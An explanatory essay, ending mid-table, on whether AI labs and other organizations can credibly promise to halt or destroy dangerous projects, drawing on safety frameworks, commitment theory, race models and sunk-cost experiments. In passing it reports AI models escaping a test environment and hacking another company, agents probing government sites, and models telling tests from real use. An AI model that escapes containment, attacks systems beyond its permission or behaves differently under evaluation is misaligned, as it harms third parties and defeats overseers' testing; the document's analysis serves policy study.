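# Can organizations credibly commit in advance to abandon or destroy a dangerous project?

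## What a promise to stop is, and how to judge whether it will be kept

Organizations that do dangerous work sometimes promise in advance to stop it. A government signs a treaty that obliges it to scrap a weapons programme by a certain date, or an AI company announces that it will stop training a model if it proves too dangerous. Such promises matter most to people who have no control over the work. For example, a minister who believes a laboratory's promise may decide not to regulate the laboratory, and a rival who believes it may slow its own work. If the laboratory then breaks its promise, they may find out too late to change their decisions.

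In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a promise of this kind when they signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The companies agreed to set their own limits on acceptable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those limits. A September 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reproduces the text. Whether anyone should have relied on this promise depends on details that are not clear from the word "stop".

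### Degrees of stopping

The mildest degree is suspension, after which work can resume at once. OpenAI suspended some training of its newest models in August 2026, a few weeks after it disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Abandonment goes further because the organization gives up the work, though it could still restart it. For example, a company might cancel a model and move the team to other projects but keep the files. Destruction removes the means of restarting. In an earlier version of its safety policy, the AI company Anthropic promised to delete a model if it could not protect the model well enough from thieves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the passage in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

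Destroying a project gives outsiders the most assurance, but it also requires the promiser to give up the most. Destruction is rarely complete, because the people who built the project remember much of how they did it.

### Commitments and decisions

A commitment to stop is a promise to suspend, abandon or destroy a project if a stated condition is met or on a stated date. That condition or date is called the trigger. A decision to stop is made at the time, without an earlier promise that required it.

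Many of the cases that people cite as precedents for keeping a promise to stop are cases of stopping without one. South Africa took apart its six finished atomic bombs around 1990 without having promised to, or even admitted that it had them. The biologists who called for a moratorium (an agreed suspension of a kind of work by many people or institutions) on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, before the Asilomar conference, were reacting to a hazard they had only just noticed. These cases show that people can stop even after putting years into a project, but not that an earlier promise would have made them stop, since there wasn't one.

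True advance commitments are less famous. Some are orders to destroy something by a fixed date, such as the last laboratory stocks of smallpox virus. Others are sunset clauses, which end a law, power or agency on a set day unless someone renews it. Because the action and the date are written down in advance, an observer can compare the promise with the outcome.

It can be unclear whether an organization that stops is keeping a promise or making a new decision. When OpenAI suspended training in August 2026, its safety policy already required it to halt development of a model at the highest danger level, but it had not announced that a model was at that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported only that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. How the suspension is classified affects what it is evidence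 for.

### The minimum about AI

Training is how an AI model learns from data. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. This stage takes the most computing power. Post-training then refines the model's abilities and behaviour. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time.

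The weights matter a great deal for any promise to stop, because whoever holds a copy can run the model and, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, can also undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Halting a training run only suspends the project, since the company still has the weights and can resume later from its last saved copy. Deleting every copy comes closest to destroying a virus stock, but a single stolen copy is enough to defeat it.

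AI companies publish their promises in safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards needed for different capabilities. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Most are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection or a halt. In OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

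A threshold can trigger a pause in the middle of pretraining. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, staff would compare a model in pretraining with a previous model that already required a higher security standard. If the new model was at least as capable and that standard was not yet met, the company would pause training.

### Five questions to ask of any promise

*Is the trigger clear, and hard to argue away?* Nobody can dispute that a date has arrived, but people can dispute whether a model has reached a given level of ability. The Carnegie primer describes the experiment that would settle whether a model can guide a novice to a biological weapon: give determined beginners the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that lacks the model. No one can run that experiment, so companies mostly run quick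 tests, such as questions about biology, which are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is probably harmless, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic (2026), for example, could no longer argue that the risk from its models was low, because they passed most of the quick tests, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and stronger models are out before such studies finish. The company called its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". A worse possibility is that the trigger never fires. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

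A promise can include a margin, so that the promiser acts when a threshold looks near, even if it is unclear whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions while they were still unsure. But when the trigger is vague, the promiser decides how to respond to that uncertainty.

*Who can reverse the stop?* When OpenAI paused training a second time, in September 2026, it said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If only a court or a foreign inspectorate could lift the halt, training would be stopped just the same, but the company could not restart it on its own.

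An organization that is free to rewrite its promise to stop can avoid stopping without breaking the promise. For example, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy in February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

*What does the promiser lose by breaking the promise?* The promiser may have to pay a fine, lose its reputation, or see staff resign. A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes the promiser for breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. For AI companies, the legal penalties are small so far. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a Californian law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear.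 AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. A fine of that size will not stop a company that wants to continue, so something else must hold it to its promise.

*Can outsiders see whether it was kept?* One part of the Seoul pledge was easy to check, the promise to publish a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Outsiders can look online for a published framework, but they can't check there whether a company has stopped a training run in its own data centre. The wording of the promises also makes them hard to check. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and they concluded that the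 commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

Verification is how outsiders establish that a project has stopped or that its products are gone. For AI, one possible form is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Even good verification cannot guarantee that machines an inspector finds switched off today will stay off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, distinguishes verification, which gives guarantees about what has happened so far, from enforcement, which gives guarantees about the future.

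A laboratory that stops while a rival continues may only hand the work to someone less careful. Promisers therefore often include an escape clause, which lets them set the commitment aside in named circumstances. The Carnegie primer recommended such clauses for early voluntary promises, under which a company might stop honouring its commitment if someone who ignored such commitments was close to building a more capable model. Promisers have a strong reason to want this, since careful developers could otherwise fall behind careless ones.

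Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that measure risk against what competitors are doing. For everyone outside the company, such a clause weakens the promise in the situation where they would most want it to hold. Stelling and colleagues warn that these clauses could lower standards across the industry. Each company can use the other's conduct to justify relaxing its own standards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic put into effect in July 2026, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A conditional commitment, a promise to act if others act too, instead makes the rival's restraint the trigger, so someone must verify the rival's conduct as well.

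### Kept but not believed, believed but not kept

A promise is credible when outsiders have good reason, beyond the promise itself, to expect the promiser to keep it. Whether it is kept depends on what the promiser wants and can do when the trigger occurs. Outsiders have to judge before then, from what they can see, so a promise can be credible and still be broken, or be kept without having been credible.

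Iraq is the standard example of a state that destroyed weapons but could not prove it. It destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present, and in 2003 it was invaded over stocks it no longer had. In the opposite case, the Soviet Union broke a promise that other states had trusted enough to accept a treaty without inspections. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which gave members nine months from entry into force to destroy their stocks, and then ran an enormous secret programme for well over a decade.

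Organizations that keep a promise to stop but get no credit for it have less reason to make the effort, and their rivals see no reason to slow down. A false promise is arguably worse than no promise if people believe it, because it leads them to skip precautions they would otherwise take.

### What the evidence can show

Theory can explain why an organization that sincerely means to stop a project may later prefer to continue. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the planner's best choice when announced but not when the time comes to carry it out. Models of time inconsistency show which arrangements ought to help an organization keep its promise, but the results depend on what the modeller assumes about the organization's aims. The models do not show how often real organizations break such promises.

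Experiments can test cause and effect by asking some people, but not others, to set a rule for quitting beforehand. Researchers can then compare how often each group falls into escalation of commitment, people's tendency to put more into a failing course because of what they have already invested. But these experiments are much smaller in scale than an organization's decisions, and a volunteer playing with small sums for an hour has no shareholders or competitors.

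Statistics on sunset laws and industry pledges can show how often promises are kept, which individual cases cannot. But most of these promises concern matters far less dangerous than weapons or frontier models, and the rate depends on what the researchers count. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve companies' AI safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed the same twelve companies and gave none of them more than half marks for a clear policy to put development on hold. The METR count alone makes the promises look much firmer than they are.

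The AI companies' record is the most relevant evidence, but it is short, since the first frameworks date from 2023. Much of it also comes from the companies' own announcements.

Case histories of weapons programmes and laboratories involve real stakes and pressure. Their main weakness is selection, because historians can study only the stops and breaches that somebody found out about. A government that promises to end a programme but continues it in secret counts as a success until a defector talks or an archive opens. Scientists who left for the West did much to expose the Soviet programme, and the treaty's record would look better today if they had stayed. Other projects end so quietly that historians never hear of them, as when a firm drops a risky line of work after an internal memo.

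The record misses some projects that continued in secret, which makes promises look more reliable than they are. It also misses some that were quietly abandoned, so organizations look less able to stop than they are. Nobody knows the size of either error, so there is no reason to think they cancel out. Some promises in the record look unbroken only because their trigger never arrived. The best partial remedy is to list all the promises before anyone knows how they will turn out, then follow up every one. The count of Seoul signatories does this, but the promise it tracks was only to publish a document.

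## Why promises to stop break down in theory, and what can hold them

An organization that promises to stop a dangerous project benefits from the promise before it has to give anything up. Regulators and rivals may hold back as soon as they believe the promise, while the condition for stopping may not be met for years. By then the organization has already had most of the benefit, so it can prefer to continue even if it made the promise sincerely and its aims have not changed.

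### Plans that are best only when announced

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard analysis of this problem. In one example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can foresee that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be better than letting them flood. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise a similar difficulty. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

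In the two-period version of the model, the government sets policy π₁ now and π₂ later, and the public makes decision x₁ now and x₂ later. x₁ depends on what the public expects π₂ to be. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ is already fixed, so the government considers only what π₂ can still change. The best overall plan would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, which adds the term (∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂W/∂x₁ + ∂W/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁), where W measures how good the outcome is. The later choice agrees with the best plan only if this term is zero, for instance because the public ignores future policy.

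The government in this model is forward-looking and makes the best choice available at each date, yet the result is worse than if it had committed in advance. For the same reason, an honest organization has a motive to make its promise binding. If outsiders can see that it will prefer to continue the project, they won't believe an announcement that it will stop, and it loses the benefit of their trust.

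Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. They also suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. This delay would prevent a company from rewriting its safety policy just as it neared the point where it had promised to stop. But they allowed an exception for emergencies, which could leave a promise to stop with no force. The arrival of a dangerous capability is an emergency, and a company would see a rival's breakthrough as one too.

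### How large a penalty it takes

A small calculation shows what a commitment device has to achieve. Let V be what going on is worth to the organization when the trigger occurs, and S what stopping is worth. If the organization breaks its promise, outsiders establish the breach with probability q, and the breach then costs it P. Going on is therefore worth V − qP on average, and the organization stops only if

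V − S ≤ qP.

Suppose that V = 100, S = 20 and q = 0.5. All numbers in this example are illustrative. The organization gains 80 by continuing, so P must be at least 160. The table changes one circumstance at a time.

| Circumstance | V | S | q | Smallest P that makes it stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 160 |
| A rival goes on | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 200 |
| The trigger is vague | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 400 |
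| An agreement binds the rival too | 70 | 50 | 0.5 | 40 |

When a rival continues, stopping means losing the race, so S falls to 0. A vague trigger doesn't change V or S, but it makes a breach harder to establish, so the necessary penalty more than doubles. If that exceeds everything the organization has to lose, no penalty will work. In the last row, an agreement with the rival makes stopping worth more, because the organization doesn't fall behind, and continuing worth less, because a breach would free the rival to resume. The agreement helps more than perfect detection would, since without it P would still have to be 80 even with q = 1.

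With the same numbers, an organization might make a promise that it will later want to break. Suppose that being believed is worth 30 at the start and that the trigger has a one in four chance of ever occurring. The average loss from a binding promise is then 20 (a quarter of 80), which is less than 30, so the promise is worth making. If the trigger does occur, the organization has already gained the 30 and would lose the full 80 by keeping its promise.

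### Removing one's own options

A penalty leaves the organization free to pay it and continue the project. An alternative is for the organization to give up that freedom. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) made this idea central to the study of bargaining. A negotiator who is free to give way will come under pressure to do so, so losing that freedom can be an advantage. One of Schelling's examples is the time lock on a bank vault, which leaves robbers with nothing to gain by threatening the clerk, because the clerk cannot open it.

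Schelling also described a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can verify the bet and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet only works if the seller knows about it. Likewise, someone who stakes a reputation on a promise needs both the promise and the outcome to be public.

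The political theorist Jon Elster extended the idea from bargaining to self-control in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Elster defines binding oneself as making a decision now that makes a later decision more likely, and it has to work through something in the outside world. A firm resolution does not count, because the person can drop it. His later chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists devices such as removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them and staying unaware that they exist.

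Destroying a project removes the option of resuming it without rebuilding. If the organization in the example destroys its work and rebuilding would cost 90, restarting is worth only 10, less than the 20 from staying stopped, so it stays stopped even if nobody is watching. This holds as long as rebuilding costs more than V − S. That can change if rebuilding gets cheaper as techniques spread, or if a rival continues. If a rival's work reduces S to 0, a restart worth 10 is attractive again, and it takes a penalty of 20 to prevent it.

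Destruction makes a stop last, but when the trigger occurs, the organization still has to choose between destroying its own work and going on. Destroying it leaves the organization with 20, and going on is worth 100 minus the expected penalty, so P must still be at least 160. The organization can avoid this problem by arranging in advance for someone else to carry out the destruction, or by making it automatic.

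### Whether a group can tie itself up

Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses having himself tied to the mast fits politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. The majority that writes a constitution mostly restrains later majorities and its present opponents. Elster pointed out that Ulysses also constrained others, since he put wax in his rowers' ears.

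He also doubted whether constitutions bind anybody. A person can hand control to someone else, but a society has little outside itself to hand control to. It can amend its constitution or ignore it. International bodies such as the International Monetary Fund can give a society more to lose from a breach, but they cannot make a breach impossible. Making amendment harder also has a drawback, because a society may one day have good reason to change its rules.

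Both doubts apply to an organization that promises to stop. The board may have changed by the time the promise has to be kept, and the new directors may see it as someone else's promise. Even the same board can release itself whenever it likes if it has the power to change the policy. However, a company is better placed than a sovereign state because courts, regulators and contract partners can hold it to its promise from outside, as long as they are willing to.

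Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in the second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), thought that kings could bind themselves by telling their judges to disobey any royal command that broke established law. But the judges then have to decide which of the king's commands to follow. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. In the story the answer is easy, because everyone knows what the Sirens do. A safety team whose directors order it to resume a halted project has a harder job, because the directors may have given in to temptation or may have learned that the danger was smaller than they feared.

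### Enforcers who would rather forgive

Even an enforcer who knows that the promise was sound may choose not to enforce it. Threatening a penalty is useful as a deterrent, but once the organization is about to continue the project anyway, imposing it may hurt both the organization and the enforcer. For example, a bank wants borrowers to believe that it will let them fail, but when a large borrower gets into trouble, the bank often recovers more by offering easier terms.

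In the base case with P at 160, the organization would give up to 80 for permission to continue. If the enforcer would accept less than 80 to allow it, both gain from a deal. A government could easily be in this position if the project brings tax revenue or military power, although people who would bear the danger have no part in the deal. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. He suggested making the bet with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined firms that specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

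Dewatripont's *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* analyses a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor from entering its market. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers can drop the terms that now hurt them both. When everyone has the same information, the competitor foresees this, so the contract does not deter it. Private information can preserve the deterrent, because the firm and its workers may then fail to agree on new terms. The later *Commitment without Reputation* examines how much commitment survives in that case.

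Courts generally refuse to enforce contract clauses that forbid renegotiation, according to *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026). The paper quotes Justice Cardozo, who wrote "Those who make a contract, may unmake it" when he rejected such a clause in 1919.

They also propose a way round the problem. In their model, an employer pays a worker partly by results to encourage effort. Once the work is done, both would gain from switching to a fixed wage, but a worker who expects the switch has no reason to try hard. Under the proposed contract, a worker who receives a new offer can secretly trigger a coin toss that makes the old terms either better or worse for her. Only she sees the result until the contract takes effect. She accepts the new offer only if the toss went against her, which makes renegotiating too expensive for the employer. In this setting, the contract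 entirely removes the temptation to renegotiate, and Attar and colleagues show that existing software for automatic contracts could run it. But the scheme relies on one party punishing the other's attempt to renegotiate. If a government and a company both want a project to continue, neither has any reason to set the scheme up properly.

### When nobody is sure of the danger

The calculation so far assumes that the organization knows what it is giving up. Often the trigger is only a warning sign, and further work may show that it was a false alarm. That gives an organization a legitimate reason to prefer suspension to destruction.

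Suppose there is an even chance that tests during a suspension will clear the project, and that resuming would then still be worth 100. Suspending is now worth 60 on average (half of 100 plus half of 20), while destroying the project is still worth 20, because rebuilding costs 90. A penalty of 80 is enough to make the organization suspend the project, but making it destroy the project takes 160. A promise to suspend is therefore easier to obtain, but the organization may be tempted to break it later. If the tests confirm the danger, it again stands to gain 80 by resuming, and only a penalty of 160 will stop it.

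False alarms are also an argument against rigid rules in general, because a promise that ignores new evidence will sometimes stop a safe project. But a promise that allows for new evidence lets the organization argue that it no longer has to stop. Schelling called this casuistry. Somebody who wants to retreat from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a new interpretation that makes the retreat consistent with the original promise. He also thought that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle than on an arbitrary number. A union can stand firm on a wage of $2.00, or on profit sharing, but hardly on $2.07½, because nobody would see why accepting $2.02 would be a defeat. A capability threshold set as a test score has the same weakness unless there is a reason for that particular score.

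The organization can also avoid learning that the trigger has occurred. If a positive test result would oblige it to stop, and the chance of one is 50%, it loses 40 on average by running the test. If it never runs the test, nobody can show that it broke the promise. A larger penalty for continuing after a positive result strengthens the incentive not to test, because without any penalty the organization could run the test and ignore the result. Elster describes avoiding knowledge as a way to resist temptation, but here it would let the organization escape its promise.

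One remedy is to have outsiders run the tests. Another is to reverse the default, so the organization must stop on a given date unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. Skipping the test then no longer helps the organization keep going. It still gains from an easy test, though, so someone else has to choose the test.

### Racing against others

Stopping is hardest when a rival will carry on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

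A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The easiest case is the one in which no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

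s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still produce a 60% chance of disaster. A higher μ lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping.

The race is more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. And if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the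 risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The model has no option to stop, but a team that dropped out would receive 1 − e if its rival succeeded. At full enmity (e = 1), it would receive nothing, however careful the rival was, which corresponds to S = 0 in the earlier table. Lower enmity makes stopping worth more, so trust between rivals can partly replace a penalty.

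The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose their precautions once, cannot respond to each other over time, and gain nothing from coming second. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge or agree to leave the equilibrium. Their result about information complicates such agreements. Rivals need to inspect each other to confirm that everyone has stopped, but an inspector may also learn how close the other side is to winning. If the agreement then collapses, the renewed race may be more dangerous than the original. This favours inspections that reveal little beyond whether work has stopped.

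### Promises that take effect when others join

A conditional commitment lets an organization offer to stop without the risk of stopping alone. In Schelling's example, two projects each cost 3, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. A would never pay for either, so B pays for both. But if B offers to carry out one project only if A carries out the other, and can credibly threaten to abandon both, A accepts because it pays 3 and gains 4 from the two projects together.

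Halting can work in the same way. Suppose each of two laboratories would lose 3 units of value by halting its own project, but each halt makes both laboratories safer, which is worth 2 units to each. A laboratory that halts alone loses 1 unit overall. If both halt, each gains 1. Neither would make an unconditional promise to halt, but each can safely promise to halt if the other does.

The condition removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but not the temptation to cheat. Once the other laboratory has halted, a laboratory that cheats gets 2 instead of 1. If the other side notices quickly and resumes work, the cheater's payoff drops to 0, which is worse than keeping the agreement. Cheating is therefore worthwhile when verification is slow or unreliable.

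With more participants, someone has to decide how many must join before the promise binds. Imagine six laboratories, where each halt still lowers the halting laboratory's payoff by 3 but raises every laboratory's payoff by 1. If the pledge takes effect once four have signed, each signatory gains 4 − 3 = 1, and the fourth has good reason to sign, since otherwise nobody halts. A fifth laboratory would gain 2 by joining but 4 by staying out. The agreement therefore stays at four members, and every laboratory would prefer to be one of the two outside it. If all six have to sign, each gains 3 and nobody can benefit from the others' restraint without joining, but a single refusal releases everyone from the pledge.

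A high threshold also means that signing carries little risk of having to stop. A laboratory that expects at least one rival to refuse can sign, take credit for its caution and carry on working. Its signature is weak evidence that it would halt, unless enough others have already signed that its own might bring the pledge into force.

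## Experiments on deciding in advance when to quit

Money already spent on a project is gone whether the organization continues or stops, so an organization that compared only future gains would ignore it. In experiments on escalation of commitment, people often count that money anyway, so they may continue even when stopping would serve their interests. In cases of time inconsistency, by contrast, the promiser would do better by breaking the promise.

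### Putting in more because the first money failed

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) started this line of research. Staw had 240 undergraduates play an executive allocating research money between a company's two divisions. Half of them chose which division would get an initial sum, read how it had done over the next five years, and then divided a further $20 million between the two. The other half made only the second decision, after reading about somebody else's first choice. Students who had picked a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it an average of about $13 million. The other three groups, whose division had done well or had been picked by someone else, gave it an average of between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million.

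Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their earlier decision, and stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Bowen (1987) objected that the bad news in such studies is often ambiguous. A division that has done badly may need more money, and a participant may be curious to see how things turn out. Brockner (1992) replied that participants in some of the studies, when asked, had said they saw the news as bad.

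In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that has spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when another firm starts selling a radar-invisible plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. Other students read that the company had not started and could spend its last $1 million on such a plane, and only 10 of 60 said yes. When the question was about a company the student was not running, 37 of 58 still wanted to finish the plane.

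However, the versions of this question differ in two ways, because the first project has used up money and is also nearly done. Garland and Conlon (1998) told some participants that a project was 20% complete and others that it was 80% complete, and the second group was more willing to put in more money. Rice (2010), in *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour*, a critical history of the field, notes that nearness to completion may explain some cases that researchers had attributed to money already spent. Either cause makes a promise to stop harder to keep as the project goes on, so an organization is more likely to obey a check early in a training run than one near the end.

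Knowing about the sunk cost error did not protect people from it. Arkes and Blumer asked students which of two ski trips they would take if they had already paid $100 for one and $50 for the other, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Among students taking an economics course that had covered sunk costs, 33% chose the $100 trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never studied economics.

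### How solid the effect is

In the best-known study outside the laboratory, Arkes and Blumer charged the first 60 season-ticket buyers at Ohio University's theatre either the full $15 or a randomly assigned price that was $2 or $7 lower. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The difference was no longer significant over the last five plays. The evidence is thin because only 54 buyers remained after exclusions, and the first-half result passes the usual 5% test only because Arkes and Blumer had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test.

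A larger field experiment with a similar design found no such effect. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water disinfectant door to door to about a thousand households in Zambia. Once a household had agreed to a price, it received a random discount, so households equally willing to buy paid different amounts. Those that paid more were no more likely to use the product.

Questionnaire studies have been replicated more successfully. Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather, and people who imagined having paid for the ticket were somewhat keener to go than those who imagined getting it free. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three earlier studies of how people avoid looking wasteful and reproduced the results of two. However, Chambers (2023), in *Mixed evidence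 for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*, assessed a replication of a study in which people had ignored lost time more readily than lost money, and found the new evidence mixed. A team that has spent years on a project may therefore find it as hard to stop as a company that has spent money on one.

People do tend to persist too long with failing projects, which researchers call escalation of commitment, but the strength of this tendency depends heavily on the situation. In a meta-analysis that pooled 35 years of research, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found support for most of the proposed causes, including responsibility for the original decision. But the pooled studies dealt far more with individuals' psychology than with the structure of organizations. Terminology also varies. Rice counted 27 labels for escalation and related phenomena, often with conflicting definitions.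 *Over and Under Commitment from Experience* (2021) contrasts the escalation studies with another body of research in which people give up too early.

### Limits set beforehand

If people escalate because of what happens after they start, setting a limit beforehand should help. Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979) tested this by giving participants a small sum of money to keep or to spend bit by bit for a chance at a larger prize. Some set a spending limit in advance, and some of those had to tell others what it was. Later reviewers cite the experiment as evidence that people escalate less when they have to answer to someone else.

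Brockner, Shaw and Rubin also found that people stayed in longer when spending continued until they acted to stop it than when they had to decide each time to spend more. This finding supports rules that halt a project unless someone actively renews it.

An audience can also make quitting harder. In Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), participants playing an administrator committed more to a failing policy when their job was insecure or the policy had met resistance. The effect of an audience probably depends on what was announced, since people lose face by exceeding a limit they announced or by stopping a project they said would succeed. AI companies usually tell regulators that they will observe limits and tell investors that their projects will succeed.

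Simonson and Staw (1992) had business students divide a brewery's marketing money between two products, and compared several ways to reduce spending on a failing one. Three worked: setting minimum results beforehand, below which the policy would have to change; making failure less threatening to the person in charge; and judging that person on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. The last two suggest that a written limit works better in an organization that does not punish people for a failed project.

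Participants in these experiments could still go past their limits. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, examined how much that matters. They began with the records of about 190,000 traders at an online broker that requires customers to set two limits whenever they buy an asset, the largest loss they will accept and the gain at which they will sell. Most traders planned to get out after a small loss and hold on for a larger gain, but then did the opposite. For example, a trader who had set a loss limit of 10% would move it to 20% once the price had fallen by 5%. When the price rose, traders tended to sell manually before reaching the gain they had planned.

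These traders had real money at stake and had set their own limits as exact numbers, but they still moved the limits because the broker allowed it.

Heimer and colleagues then ran two experiments with 940 participants, who could accept or refuse a series of fair bets and stop after any of them. One group set binding limits on their gains and losses. A second group set limits and received reminders of them, but could ignore them. A third group set no limits. More than 80% of the plans called for stopping sooner after losses than after gains, and the average participant's limit on gains was 3.81 times their limit on losses. When the limits were not binding, most people departed from them and behaved much like the group that had set none.

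People were more willing to start betting if they could set a limit, and just as willing if the limit was non-binding. They seem to have expected a reminder to make them stick to the limit, but it didn't. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment" and warn that non-binding limits could backfire by drawing in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Similarly, a voluntary promise to halt could lead a board to approve a risky project it would otherwise have rejected, and perhaps also lead a government to permit it.

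### Putting money behind the limit

A deposit penalizes people for breaking a limit they have set but leaves them free to break it. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested this with about 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered some of them an account where they could deposit their own money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. The trigger was clear, someone other than the smoker ran the test, and the smoker could not talk the bank out of the penalty.

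Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Among everyone offered it, including those who refused, the share who passed the test was 3 percentage points higher than among smokers who received no offer. A difference remained at a surprise test six months later, when money was no longer at stake. If the offer had no effect on those who refused it, the contract raised the chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points among those who signed (3 divided by 0.11). Those who signed had volunteered to risk their own money, so this large effect is weak evidence of what the contract would do for other smokers.

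A later American trial measured the same trade-off more directly. Halpern and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 2,538 smokers to usual care or to one of several programmes. Some programmes offered rewards of about $800 for quitting. Others required a $150 deposit, which successful quitters got back along with $650.

| | Reward only | Deposit required |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who accepted the programme | 90.0% | 13.7% |
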